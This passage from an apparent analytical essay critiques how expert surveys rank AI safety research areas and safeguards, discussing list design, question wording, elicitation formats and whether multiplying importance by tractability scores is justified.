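The team also edited the lists after scoring. It merged three similar projects on sharing information about threats and incidents, and filled the gaps with the next projects down. Before this editing, the auditing protocols were the only project in the top ten on both measures, with the second-highest cost-effectiveness score (1.74) and the eighth-highest importance score. The team kept them only in the importance list, so a funder who reads just the published cost-effectiveness list will miss the project with perhaps the strongest overall case.

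### Earlier surveys of safeguards

Two older surveys covered what AI companies should do. In spring 2023, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, put 50 statements to experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each statement said that companies trying to build AGI should adopt some practice, such as letting outsiders audit a model before release. Of the 92 people invited, 51 replied. Everyone had to answer 30 of the statements, and about 38 people answered each of the 20 optional ones.

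The respondents agreed with almost all the statements. On a scale from −2 to 2, the mean across all statements was 1.39, and only 4.5% of the 2,285 ratings expressed disagreement. The five most popular practices had means between 1.76 and 1.9, which are too close together for a useful ranking. The bottom of the list is more informative, since the proposal that companies notify each other before releasing a powerful model scored only 0.4.

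Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording encouraged agreement. They consider the result helpful because they wanted to find practices with enough support to become standards. It is much less helpful to someone with a limited budget, because respondents could endorse every practice without having to choose between them.

Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, partly solved this problem by making experts choose which ten of 27 measures would work best together. The 76 experts who took part, out of 303 invited, also rated each measure's effectiveness against four risks named in EU law: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, discrimination, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Most measures again scored well in these separate ratings, which used a five-step agreement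 scale. When choosing ten, almost two-thirds of the experts included independent audits before release. A ban on high-stakes uses of AI ranked higher in these combinations than in the separate ratings.

Respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. These assumptions are a sensible way to isolate a measure's value, but they exclude many reasons a safeguard might fail. Uuk and colleagues let people mark a measure as technically infeasible, and at least 91% considered each measure feasible. Those answers are little guide to cost or political difficulty. Only 7.9% of respondents worked in industry, where people would probably know most about both.

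### The surveys side by side

Of these four surveys, the one by Gekker and colleagues is closest to the IAPS survey because it includes some technical research projects, but it covers only security. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers a broader range of technical research and, like the IAPS survey, excludes policy research. Its contributors present their priorities as the outcome of a two-day conference in May 2026, so it does not belong in a table of rating surveys.

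| | O'Brien and colleagues (IAPS) | Saeri and colleagues | Gekker and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues | Schuett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item rated | Technical research areas | Risks | Security projects | Safeguards, against each of four risks | Company practices |
| Number of items | 105 | 24 | 68 | 27 | 50 |
| Experts | 53 | 272 | 14 for importance, 7 for effort | 76 | 51 |
| Ratings per item | 5.2 on average, 16 at most | 34 to 163 | At most 14 for importance and 7 for effort | At most 76 for each risk | 51, or about 38 for optional items |
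| Who rated what | Areas in categories they chose | Risks they said they knew | Full list, gaps allowed | Full list | 30 items for everyone, 20 optional |
| Scale | Five-step agreement, for importance and tractability | 100 points over five severity levels | Importance from 1 to 5, converted to −10 to 100 | Five-step agreement, plus a choice of ten | Five-step agreement, −2 to 2 |
| Rounds | 1 | 3 | 1, followed by discussion | 1 | 1 |

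### Which findings agree

The surveys agree most closely on dangerous capabilities. Saeri and colleagues' panel put dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks among the most severe risks. Schuett and colleagues found that 98% of respondents wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities, and IAPS respondents ranked research on such tests near the top. But the surveys measured different things, and someone could want every company to run the tests and still think the methods need no more research funding.

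Independent audits and incident reporting also rated well in the surveys that asked about them. Depending on the risk, 62% to 87% of the experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues thought that audits before release would be effective, and 70% to 91% thought the same of incident reporting and sharing security information. Respondents to the 2023 survey had strongly supported both audits and incident reporting, and both scored well in the survey by Gekker and colleagues. However, the Uuk and 2023 results are not fully independent, because Uuk and colleagues took many of their measures from the 2023 survey and the two teams share an author. The IAPS team excluded governance, so its results cannot be used as a further check.

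The agreement on hardware security is more informative. IAPS respondents rated confidential computing much higher for importance than for tractability. In the survey by Gekker and colleagues, it ranked fourth on importance but had one of the lowest published cost-effectiveness scores, 0.02. The two teams used different scales and definitions of cost, but both sets of experts considered the work valuable and hard. A funder can rely on that conclusion more than on the work's exact rank in either list.

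Some of the surveys' results only appear to conflict. Research on interactions between AI agents scored well in the IAPS survey, while multi-agent risks are outside the Delphi panel's top five. These results can both be right if the risk is moderate but a little money would reduce it a lot. The panel also gave environmental harm and unemployment more than a 10% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. The IAPS survey has no comparable result because its scope was technical.

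A funder can't fill the gap in the Delphi study by multiplying its severity estimates by the IAPS tractability scores, because neither the categories nor the definitions of harm match well enough. The IAPS threshold of 100 deaths is at the bottom of Saeri and colleagues' "severe" level, but its threshold of $10 billion is at the top. The tractability scores also describe what $10 million would do for a research area, which may be very different from how much it would reduce a risk.

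## How do the list of areas and the wording of the questions shape the ratings?

Surveys with different categories and definitions are hard to combine, and these choices also affect the results of a single survey. The organisers decide which areas to list and how to word each statement, and both decisions can change an area's rank even when no expert's opinion has changed.

### Gaps in the list

IAPS respondents named 16 research directions that they thought were missing from the list of 105, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that the list did not cover the whole field. It probably omits more than those 16. The question about missing areas was optional and came at the end of each category, so only people who had selected a category could say what it lacked, and hardly anyone rated privacy or fairness. Invitations also went mainly to people who had written key publications on the listed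 areas, so researchers working on omitted subjects were less likely to be invited.

The survey had only one round, so none of the 16 has a score. In a second round, the team could have asked all respondents to rate them.

In *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015) count omitting important variables among the biases that are hard to correct. They suggest prompting people for more options and asking about extreme or unusual scenarios. For example, an organiser listing AI safety research areas could ask advisers what they would want to study if AI progressed twice as fast as they expect.

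### Splitting, merging and overlap

Organisers must also decide how finely to divide the field. Cybersecurity for AI models, one of the 20 IAPS categories, has six areas, which ranked between 9th and 73rd. If the list had contained only the category, and respondents had given it the average of its six areas' scores, its promise score would have been about 12.7, ranking it in the forties. A funder would not have learned that measuring cyber threats from advanced models ranked in the top ten. Respondents might not have averaged the areas, since one person may judge a broad area by its best project and another by a typical one.

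Splitting an area has the opposite effect. Tests of dangerous abilities in particular fields took second, third and fifth place in the IAPS ranking, and the measurement of cyber threats came ninth. A single area with the average score of these four, about 19, would have come third. Evaluation research would then have held three of the top ten places instead of six. This count depends on how the team drew up the list, so it is poor evidence of how strongly experts favour evaluation.

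A small example shows how much splitting can help when ratings are noisy. Imagine 50 equally good areas whose order depends only on chance. Each has a 20% chance of reaching the top ten. Now split one of them into five, which makes 54 entries. The chance that at least one of the five reaches the top ten is

1 − (44 × 43 × 42 × 41 × 40) ÷ (54 × 53 × 52 × 51 × 50) ≈ 66%.

The effect will be smaller in a real survey, because someone who likes one part of an area usually likes the others. If the five parts always scored the same, their chance of reaching the top ten would stay close to 20%, but they would fill five of the ten places if they reached it.

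Some areas on the IAPS list also overlap. "Cyber evaluations", in fifth place, and "quantifying cyber threats from advanced capabilities", in ninth, both involve testing what a model could contribute to a cyberattack, and O'Brien and colleagues cite the same report by Britain's AI Security Institute as example work for both. The description of datacentre security mentions secure enclaves, anomaly detection, supply chain checks and encrypted computation, each of which is also a separate area in the same category. Datacentre security ranked 34th, in the middle of those four areas (23rd, 33rd, 41st and 61st), so a funder who has seen their ranks learns little more from its rank.

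In the Delphi study, the category for dangerous capabilities overlaps with the one for weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues note that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon could plausibly belong to either. Adding the two categories' probabilities of catastrophe would count some disasters twice.

Near-duplicate areas can show how stable the ratings are. The two cyber areas had similar scores, 19.13 and 18.06. However, defending against poisoned training data and hidden backdoors ranked 36th, while detecting modified models or poisoned data ranked 52nd. Their mean tractability scores were 3.75 and 3.00, with four raters each. The cause of this gap is hard to know because the descriptions differ somewhat and different people may have rated the two areas. An organiser could include a few duplicates on purpose and leave them out of the final ranking.

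### Partition dependence

Dividing a list differently can also change how people judge its items. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, asked people to assign probabilities to sets of events and found that the answers leaned towards equal probabilities for the events listed. They call this partition dependence and attribute it to people starting from equal probabilities and then adjusting too little for what they know.

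People asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week may start from an estimate of one in two, because they think of two outcomes, while people asked which day will be the hottest may start from one in seven. In a 2003 experiment by Fox and Rottenstreich, participants read part of a job applicant's recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of success. The median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a comparison with all the applicants.

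The bias was weaker among people who knew the subject, but Fox and Clemen still found it in leading experts on decision analysis. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans. They found a weaker effect than the original in most of the probability questions, and no consistent effect on which of two options people chose. Reichelson and colleagues (2017), in *Partition dependence in consumer choice*, found no reliable effect in three experiments in which 300 people picked sweets from bowls, but Ding and Feldman mention a later, successful replication of the same original study.

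These findings do not transfer directly to the IAPS survey. Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005), in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*, describe the bias in tasks where people divide something scarce, such as money or belief, among a fixed set of options. IAPS respondents could give every area a 5. A weaker, related effect might come from one of the "scaling" biases that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt list, the tendency to use all the points on a scale about equally often. A respondent with this habit would rate an area lower if the others in its category were excellent. The IAPS results show little sign of this, because the five areas in the science of evaluation all have mean importance scores between 3.80 and 4.38.

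The Delphi study is more exposed to this bias, because its experts spread 100 points over five levels of severity. An expert with no idea how severe a risk is might put 20 points on each level, which gives a 20% chance of catastrophe, close to the panel's highest estimate. With one more level below "catastrophic", the equal share would have been about 17%. The experts' estimates varied between risks, so they were not simply guessing, but the format may have pulled the estimates for unlikely catastrophes upwards. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line, and that the numbers summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Asking for a range instead of a single number would probably not help much, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same bias in upper and lower estimates.

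Funders should be most careful when they turn a ranking into a budget. *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation* (Fox, Ratner and Lieb, 2005) found that grouping changes how people divide money among beneficiaries. Williams (2020) describes an experiment on dividing aid between income groups in which the effect remained strong even when participants saw both possible groupings. If a foundation split $21 million equally among the 20 categories on the IAPS list, hardware security and cooperative AI would receive $1.05 million each. If it split the money equally among the 105 areas instead, hardware security would receive $1.4 million for its seven areas and cooperative AI $600,000 for its three. Few foundations would divide their money this mechanically, but the research suggests that they would lean toward equal shares.

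### What the importance statement measures

Because the IAPS importance statement uses the words "would significantly reduce", its ratings combine how large experts think an effect is with how confident they are that it exists. Suppose one expert is certain that a solution would cut the risk by 5% and counts that as significant. She strongly agrees with the statement and gives the area a 5. Another expert thinks a different solution is equally likely to cut the risk by 60% or achieve nothing. He is unsure whether the statement is true, so he answers "neutral" and gives his area a 3, although the average reduction he expects is 30%, six times hers.

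The statement also makes it hard to separate good areas from excellent ones. Of the 76 ranked areas, 40 have a mean importance of at least 4, and only eight are below 3. An area that would cut the risk by a tenth and one that would cut it by half can both get a 5, the highest rating.

"Risk of severe harm" can mean several things too. O'Brien and colleagues compare their threshold of 100 deaths or $10 billion to the numerical safety goals that American regulators set for nuclear reactors. A numerical threshold is clearer than the word "severe" alone, but it counts an industrial accident that kills 150 people the same as a pandemic that kills a billion. The statement doesn't specify whether respondents should consider how often such events happen or how many people die in total. A respondent who considers frequency will favour research on accidents, while one who considers total deaths may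 favour research on pandemics.

### What the tractability statement measures

The importance statement assumes a full solution in use, while the tractability statement requires only "significant, measurable" progress. An area could therefore get top marks on both questions even if $10 million would bring it only 1% closer to a solution, as long as that 1% was measurable and the full solution would be valuable. The survey had no question about how much the $10 million itself would reduce risk, which is what a funder with that amount most needs to know.

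The word "measurable" may have favoured some fields. After two years, researchers who build tests for AI models can point to a new test or a more reliable score, while a theorist may have had an important idea but have nothing to measure. Several respondents commented that research on evaluation methods offers many chances for measurable progress. The wording could explain part of the gap between evaluation and theory, though theory also tended to score lower on importance, and that question does not use the word.

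The limits of $10 million and two years lower the scores of both expensive and slow work, and a funder cannot tell from a low score which of the two it reflects. The statement also concerns *additional* money, so respondents needed some idea of what the area already receives. An extra $10 million over two years would transform the work of a group of five researchers but might make little difference to a large company laboratory.

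Organisers could test how much these limits matter by giving half the respondents a version with $100 million and ten years. If the areas stayed in much the same order, funders could worry less about the exact figures.

### Agreement bias

Some people tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Survey researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. Both IAPS statements are favourable to the area being rated, so a respondent with this tendency would give the area higher scores on both.

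Agreement bias could explain the high importance scores, but there are at least two other explanations. The team had chosen areas that already looked relevant to safety, and respondents had chosen categories they worked in. The bias cannot have been overwhelming, because only 17 of the 76 areas have a mean of at least 4 for tractability, compared with 40 for importance. If all respondents had the same mild tendency to agree, it would raise every score but hardly change the order, except near the top of the scale, where scores have little room to rise.

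A better question would ask for the size of the effect: "If researchers solved this problem and AI developers adopted the solution, how much would the risk of severe harm fall?" The options could be "less than 1%", "1% to 5%", "5% to 20%", "20% to 50%" and "more than 50%". Respondents would no longer be asked whether they agree with a statement, and their answers would distinguish an area that halves the risk from one that cuts it by a tenth. The question takes no longer to answer than the original, although many people would find it harder. They might also treat the middle option as the normal answer, so the organisers should test several sets of ranges.

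### Other ways to record an answer

The table compares six formats for a respondent who judges ten areas on one question.

| Format | Work for ten areas | What the organisers learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree | 10 answers | Whether people support a claim | Mixes size with confidence |
| Levels with descriptions | 10 answers, plus reading the descriptions | Rough size | Descriptions may not match across types of harm |
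| Probabilities over five levels | 50 numbers | Size and uncertainty | Pull towards equal shares |
| Best and worst of four | About 8 sets, if each area appears three times | Order | No sizes, and something always wins |
| Better of two | At most 25 choices with efficient sorting, or 45 for every pair | Order | Slow for long lists |
| How many times better | As many pairs, but each takes longer | Size of the differences | Answers often contradict each other |

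Levels with descriptions are a simple improvement on agreement scales, but the descriptions are hard to write. Saeri and colleagues put "authoritarian lock-in", meaning a dictatorship that nobody can remove, on the same level as a million deaths, but acknowledge that it might be closer to 100 million.

Best-worst choices remove agreement bias, because respondents cannot pick everything. The forced choice of ten measures by Uuk and colleagues used the same principle. The format is also efficient, because a respondent who picks the best and worst of four areas reveals the order of five of the six possible pairs. But respondents who think all four areas are a waste of money still have to name a best one. Organisers can fix this by also asking whether that area deserves funding at all.

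Moss (2022) argues in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* that asking how much better one item is than another is more concrete than asking what a single item is worth. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt also recommend ratio judgements, as a remedy for the biases that arise when people divide points among options. A commenter on *A peek at pairwise preference estimation in economics* says that asking for ratios directly requires more sophisticated respondents than asking for simple choices, but provides much more precision.

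### Sempere's exercises

Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tested this on six researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. They compared 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Each spent one to two hours on the task.

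The raters used an online tool that showed them two items at a time, and they entered how many times as valuable one was as the other. As *Simple comparison polling to create utility functions* (2021) explains, if A is worth 3 times B and B is worth 2 times C, then A should be worth 6 times C, so the tool can calculate the relative value of two items that nobody has compared directly. It chooses pairs with a sorting method that needs at most 45 comparisons for 15 items, while comparing every pair would take 105.

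Sempere gave one paper a value of 1 and expressed the value of every other item relative to it. When several chains of comparisons connected an item to that paper, Sempere took the geometric mean of the values they implied. For example, if three chains imply that an item is worth 60, 20 and 25 times as much as the reference paper, its value is the cube root of 60 × 20 × 25, or about 31.

The researchers mostly agreed on the order of the 15 items but not on the size of the differences. For one researcher, the most valuable item was worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable (5.1 orders of magnitude), while for another the ratio was about 4 trillion (12.6 orders of magnitude). The average was 7.6 orders of magnitude.

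Individuals also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers to a chain of three comparisons implied that one item was worth 400 times another, but when he compared the two directly, he said 33 times. Another researcher took particular care to be consistent and mostly was, but the ratio for one pair of items was either 10 or 50,000, depending on which comparisons were used to calculate it.

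Sempere had hoped to use the group's average as a best guess at the truth, but became more sceptical of this after seeing the answers. The short time and the wording may have affected the answers. Some participants were unsure whether "value" meant everything a piece of research achieved or only what would not have happened without it.

A very wide range may be justified. In the comments, Gavin Leech, the participant with the widest range, defended it by comparing a short wiki entry with the book *Superintelligence*. By his estimate, the entry has 100,000 times fewer readers, concerns an issue 1,000 times less important and contains 1,000 times fewer new points, which multiply to a factor of 100 billion. But another participant, Linch Zhang, said he had very little intuition about the impact of research he hadn't thought about deeply, because so much depends on whether a specific chain of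 events took place.

The agreement on order supports simpler formats, which collect little more than order. Still, it must be easier to rank Shannon's paper above a forum comment than to rank one type of AI evaluation above another. The disagreement on size is a reason to read the IAPS scores with caution. The top area's promise score is less than five times the bottom one's, but a five-point scale couldn't record a larger difference even if experts thought some research was thousands of times more valuable than other research.

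In a second exercise, Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to estimate the value of nine grants as ranges, using two methods. The first was the same comparison tool. In the second, they compared each grant with a reference grant of the same type, and then compared the reference grants with a year's work by Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. In many cases, the two 90% ranges that one person gave for the same grant did not overlap. The participants then talked for an hour and divided about 100 units of value among the grants, which some found less painful than the comparisons. After the discussion, different participants' ranges mostly overlapped. Sempere treats this as a weak sign of accuracy, because group pressure can also produce agreement.

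Partition dependence usually appears in tasks like dividing 100 units, and an equal split would have given each grant about 11. Yet many of the researchers assigned most of the value to a single grant. People who know the options well can evidently give answers far from an equal split.

The exercise took participants 10 to 30 hours in total, or roughly one to three hours per grant. At that rate, the 105 IAPS areas would take about 120 to 350 hours. The IAPS respondents probably spent about 17 hours in all, if each category took the advertised ten minutes, and produced a similar number of ratings per item. So the more detailed method would have taken 7 to 20 times as much expert time.

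Asking for ratios also doesn't fix vague questions. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods relative to training one more alignment researcher. Of the 61 respondents, 11 were disqualified, mostly for failing a comprehension check. The median answers implied that improving American AI policy by five percentage points was worth about as much as giving a good grantmaker $8.1 million. One reader called this implausibly low for a government that can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies. Another replied that "5%" was so badly defined that any clarification would change the estimates wildly. Readers could at least argue about the figure because they could compare it with other things money buys, whereas it is much harder to judge whether an importance score of 4.2 is too low.

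A sensible compromise is to use short ratings for the full list and ratio comparisons for the 15 or so areas that score highest. Sorting all 105 areas by ratio could take one person up to 608 comparisons, while sorting 15 would take at most 45. Sempere suggests letting people revise their own answers until they are reasonably consistent before discussing them with others. The organisers should also carry forward a few areas that divided the raters, since one or two low scores might otherwise eliminate a good area.

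## Does it make sense to multiply importance by tractability?

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's mean importance by its mean tractability because they thought an area should score high on both to deserve priority. Multiplying the factors comes from a framework for comparing global problems, in which each factor is an amount, such as dollars spent or the share of a problem solved. IAPS respondents gave levels of agreement instead, and multiplying those is much harder to justify.

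### A formula in which the units cancel

The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, created the first version of the framework. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty*, Cotton-Barratt (2014) then derived a similar formula that defined tractability mathematically. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours drew on that work for its own version.

A donor wants to know how much good an extra dollar would do. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* splits this into three factors:

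- importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

When we multiply the three factors, "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources" cancel, which leaves good done per extra dollar. Cotton-Barratt (2016) calls this step "mathematically trivial" in the talk *Prospecting for Gold*, and defends it because the separate factors are easier to interpret and measure. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* describes the formula as "assumption-free", since it holds however quickly the returns to extra money fall.

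Suppose that solving a problem would cut the risk of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, that the world spends $10 million a year on it, and that doubling this spending would solve a tenth of the problem. The second $10 million then cuts the risk by 0.01 points, or 0.001 points per million dollars. Because the factors are multiplied, the result would be zero if any of them were zero. Cotton-Barratt's example is perpetual motion machines, which would be wonderful and have hardly anyone working on them, but are a bad investment because they cannot succeed.

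The factors can vary enormously between problems. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on tackling factory farming. It therefore uses logarithmic scores, on which two extra points mean ten times as much. The problem in our example gets 12 points for importance, 6 for tractability and 8 for neglectedness. Because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, 80,000 Hours *adds* these scores, to get 26. A problem with 28 points would be ten times as good a use of money.

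### What agreement scores lack

The lowest answer on the IAPS scale counts as 1, not 0. If everyone strongly agreed that an area was important and strongly disagreed that $10 million would help, its promise score would be 5 × 1 = 5. An area with a 2 on both questions would score 4. But a funder should prefer the second area if "strongly disagree" means the money would achieve nothing.

The choice of 1 to 5 is also arbitrary. The organisers could equally have coded the answers from 2 to 6, and adding a constant *c* to every answer changes the product to

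(I + c) × (T + c) = I × T + c × (I + T) + c²,

where I is mean importance and T is mean tractability. The larger the constant, the more the ranking depends on the sum of the two scores instead of their product. Nothing in the respondents' answers determines which constant is right.

The two IAPS questions also share no unit that could cancel, since the importance question assumes a full solution and the tractability question assumes only measurable progress. This favours broadly defined areas. *ITN 201*, a guide to common mistakes with the framework, gives the example of a project to vaccinate 100 people that is redefined to include 100,000 more in a war zone, whom nobody can reach. Its importance rises about a thousandfold, although the money would still go to the same 100 people. In the original formula, tractability should fall to match, because the same money now solves a much smaller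 share of the problem. But an IAPS respondent could still call vaccinating 100 people significant progress and leave the tractability score unchanged.

Finally, a Likert scale gives the order of the answers but not the distance between them. "Strongly agree" is more than "agree", but nobody knows whether the gap between them equals the gap between "neutral" and "agree". Engineers have the same difficulty with failure mode and effects analysis, a method for deciding which possible faults in a product to deal with first. They traditionally scored each fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiplied the scores. A life-threatening fault with scores of 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, and so does a minor annoyance with scores of 2, 6 and 5. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) objects that multiplication is not defined on scales that give only an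 order. The car industry body AIAG and its German counterpart VDA (2019) have replaced the multiplication with tables that assign a priority to each combination of scores.

Whether organisers should multiply or add the scores depends on what they assume about the distance between them. If a 4 means twice as much as a 2, they should multiply. If each step up the scale stands for an equal ratio, say ten times as much, they should add, because an area with scores of 4 and 3 has a value proportional to 10⁴ × 10³ = 10⁷.

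### Two areas that swap places

Two adjacent items in the IAPS ranking show the difference. Research on better elicitation mechanisms (ways to find out what people want from an AI system) came 43rd, and access control came 44th.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation mechanisms from humans | 3.60 | 3.67 | 13.20 | 7.27 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 | 7.50 |

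Multiplying importance by tractability puts elicitation 1% ahead of access control. If we add the two ratings instead, access control leads by 0.23 points, which makes it worth about 1.7 times as much (10 to the power of 0.23) if each point stands for a tenfold difference. Access control also leads, by 21.56 to 21.47, if we multiply but code the answers from 2 to 6 instead of 1 to 5.

We can see why by writing the product another way:

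I × T = ((I + T)² − (I − T)²) ÷ 4.

The second term is a penalty for unequal scores. Access control has a gap of 2.00 between importance and tractability, which lowers its score by one point. Without that penalty, it would have scored 14.06 and tied for 35th place.

### Multiplying before or after averaging

O'Brien and colleagues could have multiplied each person's two answers and then averaged the products, instead of averaging first. Suppose one rater gives an area 5 for both questions and another gives it 1 for both. The mean for each question is 3, so the promise score is 9, but the average product is (25 + 1) ÷ 2 = 13. If one rater had answered 5 and 1, and the other 1 and 5, the promise score would still be 9, but the average product would be 5.

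The average of the raters' products differs from the product of their average scores by the covariance between importance and tractability, which is positive when the people who consider an area more important also consider it more tractable. If the scores measured real quantities and each rater was equally likely to be right, the average product would be the better estimate of an area's value. But covariance can also arise because some raters give high scores on both questions and others give low scores on both, which doesn't justify ranking an area higher.

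The method matters most for areas where experts disagree. For verifiable and robust AI architectures, only one set of tractability answers fits the published figures: five 5s, one 4, two 3s, one 2 and three 1s. If the same 12 people answered both questions, the average of importance times tractability could be anywhere from 11.25 to 15.33, depending on who gave which answers. The area officially ranked 45th, but against the other areas' published scores, that range would place it anywhere from about 55th to 26th.

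Respondents could skip either question, so an area's importance and tractability ratings sometimes come from different people. In 22 of the 76 ranked areas, the two questions received different numbers of ratings. The top-ranked area, emergence, has three importance ratings, all 5s, and four tractability ratings. If the person who did not rate its importance had given it a 3, its promise score would have been 19.13 instead of 21.25, and it would have tied for fourth place. Organisers should publish a second ranking that uses only ratings from people who answered both questions.

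### The same fault in risk matrices

Many organisations rank hazards with a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of frequency and severity categories. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, a matrix can perform worse than random choice.

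Suppose frequency and severity are each measured from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as "high". A hazard is rated high risk if both are high, medium if only one is, and low if neither is. Now suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.1 and frequency 0.65 is rated medium, although its true risk, frequency times severity, is 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.35 and frequency 0.40 is rated low, but its true risk is 0.14. In this example, every hazard rated medium is less risky than every hazard rated low.

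*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested this on 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from blood transfusions. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix put infections whose risks differed a thousandfold in the same "low" category, but it did not put any of the real infections in the wrong order. The reversal appeared only after the team added artificial cases to fill gaps in the data. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them.

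The IAPS data are less exposed to the worst version of this problem because mean importance and mean tractability are positively correlated (about 0.5) across the 76 ranked areas. But a funder choosing between important, difficult security work and easier, less important projects faces the kind of comparison that Cox warns about.

### How much the choice of rule changes

*Add or Multiply?* (Tofallis, 2014) gives a serious argument for multiplication. Scores measured in different units must be converted to a common scale before people can add them, and different conversions can produce markedly different rankings. Multiplication avoids this, because switching one factor from dollars to euros multiplies every product by the same number. This doesn't help IAPS much, since both of its questions already use the same five answers. Its problem is where to put zero on that scale, and addition is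 safer there because moving the zero changes every sum by the same amount, which doesn't affect the ranking.

The product is also simple, and it favours areas that are strong on both questions, though only mildly. It produces almost the same ranking as the sum. Re-ranking the published table by sum leaves the first eight areas in place, apart from ties. Research on the mechanisms and limits of LLM reasoning rises from 12th to joint ninth, access control from 44th to joint 36th, and supply chain integrity from 41st to joint 33rd. No other area moves more than four places. The rankings are similar because only nine of the 76 areas have a gap of more than one point between their scores, and a one-point gap lowers the product by only a quarter of a point compared with two equal scores that have the same sum.

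Experience with the CHNRI method also suggests that moderate changes to the rule often make little difference to which options rank highest. Organisers can ask patients, officials and members of the public how much each criterion should count. Yoshida, Wazny and colleagues describe a South African exercise on child health in which 30 such people increased the weight of equity by 30% and reduced that of answerability and ethics by 19%. The order changed somewhat, but the top 20 research options remained the same.

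More different rules do produce different rankings of the IAPS areas, as these examples show ("=" marks a tie):

| Area | Product | Sum | Lower of the two scores | Importance alone | Tractability alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and task-specific scaling | 1 | 1 | 2= | 1= | 2= |
| CBRN evaluations | 2 | 2= | 1 | 5= | 1 |
| Mechanisms and limits of LLM reasoning | 12 | 9= | 35= | 1= | 38= |
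| Better elicitation mechanisms | 43 | 44 | 31= | 53= | 31= |
| Access control | 44 | 36= | 67= | 3= | 71= |

The choice of rule hardly affects the first two areas, but it moves access control from near the top to near the bottom.

### Alternatives to a single score

The simplest alternative is to publish separate rankings for importance and tractability. Only four IAPS areas are in the top ten of both, and they are also the top four by promise score. The other six in the importance top ten include access control, supply chain integrity and confidential computing. Multiplying every importance score by 1.5 would not move these areas up a ranking based on the product, because every product would rise by half and the order would stay the same. A funder who wanted importance to count for more would have to square the importance scores or raise them to some other power.

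Plotting importance against tractability keeps both scores visible and shows which comparisons depend on how the scores are combined. Emergence scores at least as high as every other area on both questions, except that CBRN evaluations score higher on tractability, so any rule that rewards higher scores will put one of those two first. Elicitation and access control each score higher than the other on one question, so their order depends on how readers weigh importance against tractability.

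Minimum thresholds suit a funder who will not support an area that scores too low on either question. The cutoff needs care, because a small difference in ratings can decide whether an area passes. Pluralistic value alignment scored exactly 4.00 on both questions, with four raters each, so a single answer one point lower would have put it below a threshold of 4. The CHNRI method also allows thresholds, but Yoshida and colleagues found that organisers rarely used them. Those who did typically set them at 25% to 30% of the maximum, too low to exclude many ideas.

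Organisers could also ask directly how much an extra $10 million would reduce the risk of severe harm, and would then need no rule for combining answers. *ITN 201* favours direct estimates in some cases, partly because errors multiply. If the estimates of importance and tractability are both three times too high, their product is nine times too high. 80,000 Hours splits the question because people find the direct version hard to answer. Organisers could ask the direct question only about a shortlist of areas and investigate any area whose answers conflict with its promise score.

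### Does the score need neglectedness?

The IAPS score has no separate factor for neglectedness, and it may not need one. *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* defines tractability as the share of a problem that an extra dollar would solve. Multiplying this by importance already gives the good done per dollar. Existing funding matters only because it affects how much the next dollar can achieve.

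Suppose that every doubling of total funding solves another 10% of a problem. An extra $10 million would then solve another 10% of a problem that has received $10 million so far, but only 1.9% of an otherwise identical problem that has received $70 million. Respondents who know both totals should therefore give the first problem a higher tractability score. If the organisers also multiplied by neglectedness, they would count the same advantage twice.

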